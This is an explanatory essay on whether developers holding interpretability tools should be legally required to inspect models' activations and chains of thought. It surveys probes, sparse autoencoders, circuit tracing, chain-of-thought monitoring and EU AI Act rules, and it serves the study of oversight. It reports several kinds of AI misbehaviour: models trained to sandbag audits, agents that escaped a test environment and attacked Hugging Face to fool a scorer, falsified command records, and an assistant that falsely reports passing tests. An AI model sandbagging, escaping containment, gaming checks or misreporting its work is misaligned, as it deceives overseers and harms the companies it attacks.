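# Should organisations with interpretability tools be obliged to inspect their AI models' reasoning?

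## What it means to inspect a model's reasoning, and what a duty to do so would contain

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce text through a very large calculation. Interpretability is the field in which researchers try to work out what a model represents and computes during that calculation. Several AI developers now have some interpretability tools, though these give only a partial picture. A duty to inspect would be a legal or regulatory obligation for a company with such tools to examine its model's reasoning, in addition to testing how the model behaves.

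### What there is to look at

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read, but nobody writes the instructions in a language model. Its developer sets up a network of simple arithmetic units and trains it on an enormous quantity of text, using a procedure that gradually adjusts billions of numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that these systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

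An examiner can inspect a model's weights, its activations and its chain of thought. Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, from those weights and a particular input to produce each word of output. They exist only for that input. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many current models write out in ordinary text before they answer or act.

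*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's chain of thought can be more than commentary. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces a single token (a word or piece of a word). If a calculation is too long for one pass through the layers, the model has to write out intermediate steps and take them back in as input. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory on hard tasks, but the model doesn't have to put its reasoning into words on easier ones.

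### Four methods

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one thing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they did it at Google DeepMind for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts through the model, recorded the activations at one layer near the middle, and fitted a classifier to separate the two groups. In the simplest kind of probe the classifier is a list of coefficients w, and the score for a text of n tokens is an average over the activations x at each token:

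score = (1/n) Σ w · x

The inspection produces a single score. If the score passes a threshold, the developer can intervene. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

A deception probe needs a definition of deception, which limits what a high score means. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train their probes to flag statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing a statement is false when, for example, the result of an earlier step in the same conversation plainly contradicts it. Their definition does not require intent or cover true statements that mislead.

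Reading activations one number at a time reveals little, because a model represents more concepts than it has units, and most single units respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates these concepts. Researchers train it to reconstruct the activations from a large set of components, with a penalty that lets only a few be active at once. Many of these components, called features, match ideas a person can recognise; one of Amodei's examples is music that expresses discontent. The result is a long list of the concepts active at each token. Amodei reports over 30 million features found in one mid-sized model. According to a June 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax and irrelevant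 to safety.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how such concepts lead to one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a more readable stand-in for part of the model's network. For one chosen prompt, they add corrections until the stand-in's output matches the original exactly. They then compute how strongly each active feature affects later ones and draw a graph of how the prompt led to the response. They prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth. Because the stand-in may work differently from the original, they also alter features in the original and check that the effects agree with the graph. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes an example in which the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a step for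 "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin", and when they replaced it with "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

Chain-of-thought monitoring uses the reasoning a model writes out and doesn't require examining its activations. Korbak and colleagues define a monitor as an automated system that reads the chain of thought together with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response, replace it or look more closely. When models have misbehaved, their chains of thought have often contained explicit statements of it, such as "Let's hack", which anyone can read. A passage with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence, since the model may have done the relevant reasoning in its activations.

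Researchers have also recently tried to produce text from activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer plain-language questions about a model's activations, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning activations into written descriptions.

### How inspection differs from testing and from explaining

Behavioural testing supplies inputs and judges outputs. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that it can detect a failure without showing where the failure comes from. In tests for deception, the output may also be the lie itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that deny having a certain hidden goal in the same words, one truthfully and the other falsely. Nobody could tell the two apart by reading the answers, but a probe on the activations did so in most cases.

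The usual terms for access fit this distinction badly. Black-box examination covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box examination includes access to the internals. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes the chain of thought, when evaluators can see it, as black-box access, so a rule requiring "white-box inspection" might leave out the one form of internal reasoning that anybody can read. "Grey-box" is worse because its meaning varies between papers. The same paper uses it for limited access to activations, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of the model's use of software tools, without any internals.

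Inspecting a model's reasoning is also different from explaining a decision to the person it affects. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has demanded that lenders name the specific behaviour responsible when they refuse credit on the basis of spending data. Such rules concern systems and decisions, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), and a company running an AI agent would more likely satisfy them by reconstructing the agent's inputs, actions and approvals than by producing its chain of thought. An inspection looks for tendencies across many cases, and a company could complete one without telling customers anything.

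### Who holds the tools

Mostly developers have the access needed to inspect a model's reasoning. Their own teams can have full access to a model's internals and training, while outside researchers often can only query the deployed product, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that companies resist giving more access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. They have continued to resist since a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the same paper, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices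 on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Governments are usually in the same position as outside researchers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats the external regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who depends on the company's cooperation for any deeper access. That could change. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) cites a New York Times report from May that the Trump administration was considering federal access to new models before release. Such access would not necessarily include the models' activations, though.

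Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with enough hardware can compute the activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers free sparse autoencoders for every layer of its open Gemma 3 models, and Anthropic (2025) has released a circuit-tracing library that works on popular open-weight models. Orgad and colleagues note that worries about the most powerful models motivate much of this research, yet those models are often proprietary.

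### Five elements of a duty

If the rule were only "developers must inspect their models' reasoning", a regulator or court would have to decide who owes the duty, what triggers it, what developers must examine, how well they must do it, and what must happen after a finding.

Who can owe the duty depends partly on who has access to the model. A hospital that rents a closed model has its own prompts and logs but not the weights, so it could not run a probe even if the law required it. At most, it could ask the supplier for a result, since the developer can run one. With an open-weight model, both can run a probe, and the rule would have to specify whether the hospital takes on the duty when it obtains a copy.

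The duty to inspect could apply when training ends, when the model is released to the public, or after an accident. Public release is the obvious choice, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that obligations tied to "deployment" or to placing a product on the market may miss a model that a company uses only in-house, for example to write software with access to the company's code and infrastructure. Outsiders would also have trouble noticing internal use, since it produces few of the signs that a launch does.

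Besides naming activations or the chain of thought as the thing to examine, the rule must specify the inputs (a set of test prompts, say, or a sample of live traffic) and the flaw to look for, because both activations and the chain of thought arise only when the model runs on something. Requiring full access would demand more than some audits need, since deeper access does not always help. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large a probe it could train. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access. For catching a developer who passes off a response to one input as the response to another, the depth of access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, access to one hidden layer made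 the crucial difference, and access to further layers did not.

A duty to run a probe would also need a quality standard, since a developer could otherwise set the threshold so high that the probe never flags anything. The standard would have to cover the detection rate (the share of real flaws the tool flags), the false alarm rate (the share of sound cases it flags wrongly), and who decides the balance between them. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic when choosing thresholds for a commercial product, but a regulator worried about missed deception might well give more weight to the detection rate. The test cases matter as much as the threshold. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites results in which probes do well on models instructed to deceive but badly after certain kinds of reward-based training.

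The last element is what the company must do with its findings. Orgad and colleagues distinguish insights, which are what interpretability work finds out, from actions, which are decisions people would not otherwise have made. A duty that covered only insights would let a company release the model whatever the inspection found. Stronger versions would require the company to investigate the finding, tell a regulator, retrain the model or hold it back. Korbak and colleagues recommend something in between for monitorability, a related measurement of how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect or predict a model's behaviour. They suggest that developers publish the results in the system card, the document that reports a model's tests at release, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

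### Using, acquiring and reporting

How demanding a duty to use available interpretability tools would be depends on the tool. A probe costs very little to run because it uses activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers they compared them with. Having a second model of similar ability read every exchange could double running costs. As of 2025, circuit tracing took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words.

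A duty to acquire the tools would be a larger demand. To make Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, for open models of at most 27 billion parameters each. Ameisen and colleagues likewise warn that their method takes significant resources up front, though these are spread across later uses. Probes take fewer resources to build, and Hollinsworth and colleagues have published the 163,016 labelled transcripts they used to train theirs.

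The border between the two demands is unclear. Researchers fit a probe to the activations of one particular model, so a company might have last year's probe and a good set of labelled examples but no probe fitted to this year's model. Whoever writes the rule would need to decide whether refitting the probe counts as using it.

"Report whether you used them" requires neither use nor purchase. Amodei, who thought it too early to mandate inspection, favoured disclosure of this kind.

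### The unused probe

Suppose a developer, Halden, has a deception probe but releases a new coding assistant without running it. Two months later, customers discover that the assistant has been reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. Did Halden breach a duty to inspect?

If the rule requires a developer with such a probe to run it before release, Halden has broken the rule. If the duty falls instead on the businesses that deploy the assistant, Halden has not broken the rule, but its customers have, and they had no means of obeying it. If the duty begins with any use at all, Halden's breach began in the spring, when its own engineers started using the assistant. If the rule requires only a check of the chain of thought, and Halden ran a monitor over that, it complied, whatever the probe would have shown.

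The effect of a quality standard could depend on how the rule is written. If Halden had fitted its probe to an earlier model and had no evidence that it worked on this one, a rule that covers only validated tools would require nothing of Halden, whereas a rule that requires validation would put it in breach for failing to validate the probe. If Halden had instead run the probe, seen high scores and released the assistant anyway, it would have satisfied a bare duty to look but broken a duty to investigate findings before release. It would have broken that second duty even if an investigation would have cleared the assistant, which is possible because probes raise false alarms.

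Halden has a rival that never built a deception probe. A duty to use existing tools would not apply to the rival, and it would give Halden a reason to regret building its own probe. A duty to acquire such tools would apply to both. Under a duty to report, each could comply with a line in its system card. Halden would state that it had a deception probe and did not run it, and the rival would state that it had none.

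## What inspection has found so far, and what it has missed

Halden left its probe unused, and whether its customers lost anything as a result depends on what the probe would have shown. A duty to inspect is worth having only if activations or chains of thought reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted a flaw or set up a situation that invited misbehaviour. Some also comes from one serious real incident, after which outside investigators read the reasoning of the AI agents involved.

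### What developers report at release

Anthropic analysed a Claude model's activations during a safety audit in 2025. Orgad and colleagues cite this as interpretability work with a specific practical use and supporting evidence, but they do not mention any decision about the model that the analysis changed. They consider such successes a small part of the literature. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful in practice flagged 21.8% of submitted papers as offering too little that anyone could act on.

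OpenAI relies heavily on the chain of thought to monitor its models. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, the company monitors everything Astra and similar models do when used inside the company, including their chains of thought. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. For outside customers, OpenAI runs a similar monitor whenever Astra uses software tools, at a computing cost it calls significant. So at least one leading developer already routinely inspects some of its models' reasoning, although no law requires it.

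### A game with planted underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hid such an ability could be released with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with outside researchers to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

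A red team prepared five models. It trained two, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much weaker model unless their input contained a password. The password let a referee confirm that the hidden ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. The other three models were sound, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with idle layers to make it look larger.

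A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on the activations. They judged one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three models that were not sandbagging and at 25% for Cedar, which was, and they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were right that Oak was sandbagging, but partly for the wrong reason, because their strongest suspicion concerned a set of reasoning puzzles on which Oak was not underperforming.

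A single team used both black-box and white-box methods, so the game can be used to compare methods but not teams. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts worked poorly because Cedar's wrong answers looked just like those of the weak model it imitated. The probes did better, indicating deception in Cedar on many tests. The blue team would have made somewhat better predictions by following the probes, but did not trust them enough. Double negatives could also trigger the probes, and the team had trouble calibrating the scores and checking what they meant.

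In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The team trained a model on one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on that test jumped. Cedar's did, and the team reversed its verdict on that model. It also narrowly cleared Maple, at 49%, but wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak to 49% as well, so it finished with two of the five models right. The team ran out of time to try the training on the hacking exercises, where later analysis suggests it would have exposed Oak.

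This training was the blue team's most effective way of detecting sandbagging, though it does not inspect the model's reasoning. The auditor needs the weights but never looks at an activation or a chain of thought. If a law had obliged the blue team to run probes first, the team might have had even less time for this training. The training also sometimes raised the scores of sound models, so it was less reliable at identifying sandbagging than at removing it.

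It is uncertain how far these results apply to real models. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in words, and monitoring their chain of thought would have found nothing. A model that plans its own underperformance might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the auditor. The rules also favoured white-box methods in one respect, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box detection but not probes. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate detection rates, because they had only one blue team and ten models, including those from an earlier trial game.

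Their game was inspired by one that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, about a model with a hidden objective, but it added the sound models as decoys. Without decoys, a game can test whether auditors find a real flaw, but not how often they would accuse a model that has none. After the game, when everyone knew which models were which, both teams tried sparse autoencoders and probes aimed specifically at sandbagging, which showed some promise.

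### How much a chain of thought gives away

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how much a reader can learn from a model's chain of thought. According to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the researchers built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, a second AI model acts as the monitor, and the researchers know independently what it should find.

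In an intervention evaluation, researchers give a model the same task with and without an added element, such as a note that a Stanford professor has indicated the answer is D. If the model chooses D much more often with the note, the note must have influenced some of those answers, and a monitor reading the model's reasoning should find signs of that influence. A more realistic version adds a patient's own guess at the diagnosis to a medical case.

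A process evaluation uses problems that have only a few known ways to solve them. One question asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its lifetime and the distance it travels before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve it, all using relativity. When a model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of these methods in the chain of thought.

Outcome-property evaluations use situations in which the outcome itself reveals misconduct. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have tampered with something. The monitor then has to judge whether the model misbehaved.

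Guan and colleagues combine the monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate into one score:

score = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, one that flags everything scores zero, and one that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.98. The researchers preferred this measure to plain accuracy because models misbehave at different rates, and accuracy can change with the rate even when the monitor gets no better or worse.

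However, the score can overstate the monitor's performance. In the example of the professor's note, suppose a model picks D 25% of the time without the note and 85% of the time with it. Nobody can tell which answers the note caused, but it must have caused at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or 71%, of the D answers. The researchers therefore give a monitor that flags 71% of them a perfect detection rate. But if the model follows the note 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the note caused 94% of the D answers. A monitor could then miss a quarter of the real cases and still get a perfect detection rate. In process evaluations, the researchers could not clearly define sound cases, so they assumed a false alarm rate of zero.

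Even so, the main comparison supports inspection. GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, got middling results when it saw only a model's actions and final answers, significantly better results when it saw only the chain of thought, and generally the best results when it saw everything. Longer chains of thought also tended to reveal more. The comparison of frontier models excluded the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series, because their developers give outsiders only a summary of the reasoning.

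One exception is a set of environments called Flaky-tools, where the model cannot complete its task because a tool fails or some information is missing, and it misbehaves if it claims success or hides the problem. The researchers found chains of thought with no trace of this misconduct, and they suggest that such a false claim is simple enough to make without written reasoning. Halden's assistant did much the same thing when it reported tests it had never run, so a monitor on its chain of thought might well have found nothing. Monitors also did very poorly on a test of whether a model sides with the user when judging personal disputes.

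In the other outcome-property environments, the detection rates were fairly high, and false alarms caused most of the low scores. The researchers expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic but did not calibrate their monitors for it.

These measurements can go out of date quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported, based on two large training runs, that reward-based training at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, though it warned that larger runs might. In September 2026 its *Safety overview* stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

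OpenAI released Astra on the day it published this finding, and argued that the model was better behaved overall. Its evidence included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if the system raising those flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

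### What the Hugging Face agents had written

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example so far of what inspection adds in a real incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provided two of the three outside investigators. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

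OpenAI had given the agents exercises from a cybersecurity benchmark in which they had to use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

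The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to get the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct strings, but they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

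METR used an AI model to label the motives in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each agent. The labels showed an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89, so the two often occurred together. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. An investigator could also have learned much of what happened from the agents' messages to one another, without access to their reasoning.

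The chains of thought were more distinctive in showing what the agents understood about their own conduct. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment. One acknowledged this and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent decided to stay out because the activity was malicious, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did. METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to. A record of actions would have shown that no alert arrived, but not that agents had hardly considered sending one.

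Reading the reasoning also helped where agents had falsified records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, aimed at an imagined scorer rather than at people. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, and one described in its reasoning how such a test had worked. An auditor who looked only at the recorded actions would have relied on the part of the record that the agents were trying to falsify.

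Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught some errors, expect that others remain, and cannot rule out that the model misled them. A company under a duty to inspect would have to delegate in much the same way if its agents produced this much text.

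All of this reading took place after the attack. METR's timeline gives some reason to think earlier inspection would have helped. OpenAI has said agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal system, which led to a security investigation. Three days later OpenAI allowed the experiments to restart, and the attack followed. The agents wrote about their plans openly enough that a monitor would have had plenty to flag. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so METR did not examine whether a monitor was running or what it would have caught.

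### Detecting an error without correcting it

If an inspection finds a problem, a company might hope to repair the model with the same tools. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine. They gave two small language models 400 short patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign, and asked the models to pick out the patients who needed urgent attention. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

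The researchers then trained probes on Qwen's activations to separate hazardous cases from benign ones. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. They call the difference between 98.2% and 45% a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

That number can mislead, because it subtracts one kind of measure from another. A probe with an AUROC of 98.2% would not necessarily catch 98.2% of hazards, because its detection rate depends on the threshold. The mix of cases may also have made the hazards easier to detect. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones came from real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe scored well above that, but some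 of its success may reflect differences in writing style.

Even if the true gap is smaller, the attempts to close it went badly. The most successful method took the average difference between Qwen's activations on hazards it had caught and on hazards it had missed, and added a large multiple of that difference to its activations while it was answering. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards (24%) and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. With a smaller multiple, it corrected 5 and spoiled 5.

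The other model was built so that people can adjust its internal concepts directly. By adjusting them, the researchers corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards in the physician-written cases but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting randomly chosen concepts did about as well.

The starkest result came from a sparse autoencoder, in which the researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Turning up the 20 strongest changed none of the outcomes. This shows that a long list of relevant features can be useless for changing what a model does. A larger autoencoder might still work, since this one was small and trained only on text from the same 400 cases. Broader evidence is also discouraging. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

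A duty to inspect could still be useful when the flaw that inspection finds can't be corrected inside the model. A hospital that could run the probe could send every case above some threshold to a nurse, whatever the model had answered, without first repairing the model. A rule that required a company to fix the flaw through the model's internals would require something that none of the methods in this study could do reliably. The company could still retrain the model, restrict its use or add human review.

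### The chance of finding a real problem

The usefulness of a required inspection depends on how many flaws the tool detects, how many false alarms it raises, and how common the flaw is. OpenAI's score deliberately leaves out how common the misbehaviour is, so it is good for comparing models but a poor guide to what an inspector would find in practice.

Suppose Halden's assistant completes 2,000 coding sessions and makes a false report in 100 of them. A sensitive monitor that catches 80% of the false reports and wrongly flags 20% of the sound sessions would raise 80 correct alarms and 380 false ones. A more cautious monitor that catches 65% and wrongly flags 1% would raise 65 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Both score about 0.64. If only two of the 2,000 sessions contained a false report, the sensitive monitor would raise about 400 false alarms to catch one or two false reports, and Halden's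 staff would probably stop reading the alarms.

Nobody knows what share of commercial models have a serious hidden flaw, so there is no reliable way to calculate how often a mandatory inspection of a whole model before release would find one. Experiments with planted flaws don't help estimate that share, because the researchers put the flaws there themselves.

Inspection seems most likely to catch misconduct that takes many steps to plan and that nobody has trained the model to hide. Agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote about such plans at length, and chain-of-thought monitors did fairly well on most of OpenAI's tests of misbehaviour. Inspection is less likely to catch a brief lie, which may leave nothing in the chain of thought, and Astra suggests that such lies may be even harder to catch in newer models. Probes could catch some of them, but auditors have to trust the results enough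 to act on them. In the UK game the auditors did not, and a regulator who had followed their first report would have cleared Cedar for release and held back three sound models.

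## What written rules already require

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York require developers of advanced AI to assess risks, keep records and report certain incidents, but they do not expressly require anyone to examine a model's activations or read its chain of thought. A voluntary EU code comes closest, as its signatories agree to give outside evaluators access to chains of thought and to keep their testing at the state of the art.

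### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models that underlie many of them. A system counts as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or border control, or if it forms part of a product already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

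In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin for Annex III systems in August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

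| Provision | Subject | Applies from | Does it require looking inside a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | What deployers must be able to understand | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No, but it permits it |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No, but it mentions interpretation tools |
| Annex IV | Technical documentation | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No, but it permits it |
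| Article 55 | Testing of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Not by name, but it requires state-of-the-art tools |
| Article 86 | Explanations for individuals | 2 August 2026 | Silent |

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, under the amended transitional provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

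Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical capabilities for explaining its output. Interpretability tools could help a provider meet some of these requirements, and the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help. But a provider could also meet the requirements with good instructions and honest accuracy figures.

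The wording of Article 14, in the same consolidated text, is more suggestive. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The word "available" is weak support for obliging a provider to use whatever tools exist, because the tools are only an example of what to take into account, and the whole paragraph applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph is also narrower than a duty to inspect, since it concerns whether a person can make sense of an output while the system is in use.

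Emergency patient triage, a use listed in Annex III, illustrates how much Article 14 might require. Basu and colleagues found that a probe could identify many hazardous cases that the model had missed. If the maker of a triage system had such a probe but did not show its score to the nurse beside the model's answer, a regulator might reasonably ask why. The maker could reply that it had trained nurses to check the answers and warned them how often the model misses an emergency. Article 14 does not rank these measures, so the reply might well be enough.

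The European Commission's *Annex IV*, as it stood in May 2026, lists what a provider must put in the technical file for a high-risk system, including the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and the "relevance of the different parameters". The last phrase appears among the design specifications, which record what the developers decided, though it could be read as requiring an explanation of what the billions of numbers in a language model do. A provider can describe how it trained a model without knowing what the model learned. Researchers have tried to turn circuits into statements for this file, but Annex IV does not oblige providers to do so.

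The file must also contain the provider's validation and testing procedures, with signed and dated test reports. If a provider used a probe in its validation, it would have to include the results. A provider that never ran one would have nothing to include, so the documentation rule by itself gives companies little reason to use probes and some reason to avoid them. The amended Act also lets smaller companies give the Annex IV information in simplified form, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an annotated text of the Act.

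These rules may not apply to Halden, the imaginary developer with the unused probe. A general coding assistant does not appear to be a high-risk system, however capable the model behind it. Any duty under the Act to inspect that model would have to come from the rules for general-purpose models.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 covers what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones and whose failures could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

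Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of such models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The only kind of evaluation the article names is adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They can do this using only the model's inputs and outputs. The article doesn't define the other tools, so a probe could be one of them. Whether a provider has to use it depends on what "the state of the art" means at the time.

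The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording, according to the annotated *Article 55* on euaiact.com. The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers whose models were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce it by demanding information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

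A provider can show compliance in three ways. It can follow an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once such a standard exists, the law presumes that a provider that follows it complies, as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

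### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Joining is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets Article 55, which providers must satisfy whether or not they join. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter soon after publication as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

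Independent experts drafted the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The chapter's first recital states that appropriate measures will often require signatories "to adopt at least the state of the art". A signatory may use something less advanced if it conclusively rules out the risk. Recitals guide the reading of a legal text and do not usually create duties themselves, but several of the chapter's binding measures repeat the phrase.

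The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers have accepted as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A method could therefore be state of the art before most companies use it, and companies could not exclude it from the definition simply by declining to adopt it.

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, as the red team did with Cedar. The list does not name interpretability, and all of its examples can be carried out by watching what a model does. But they are only examples, so the omission doesn't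 exclude probes or chain-of-thought monitoring.

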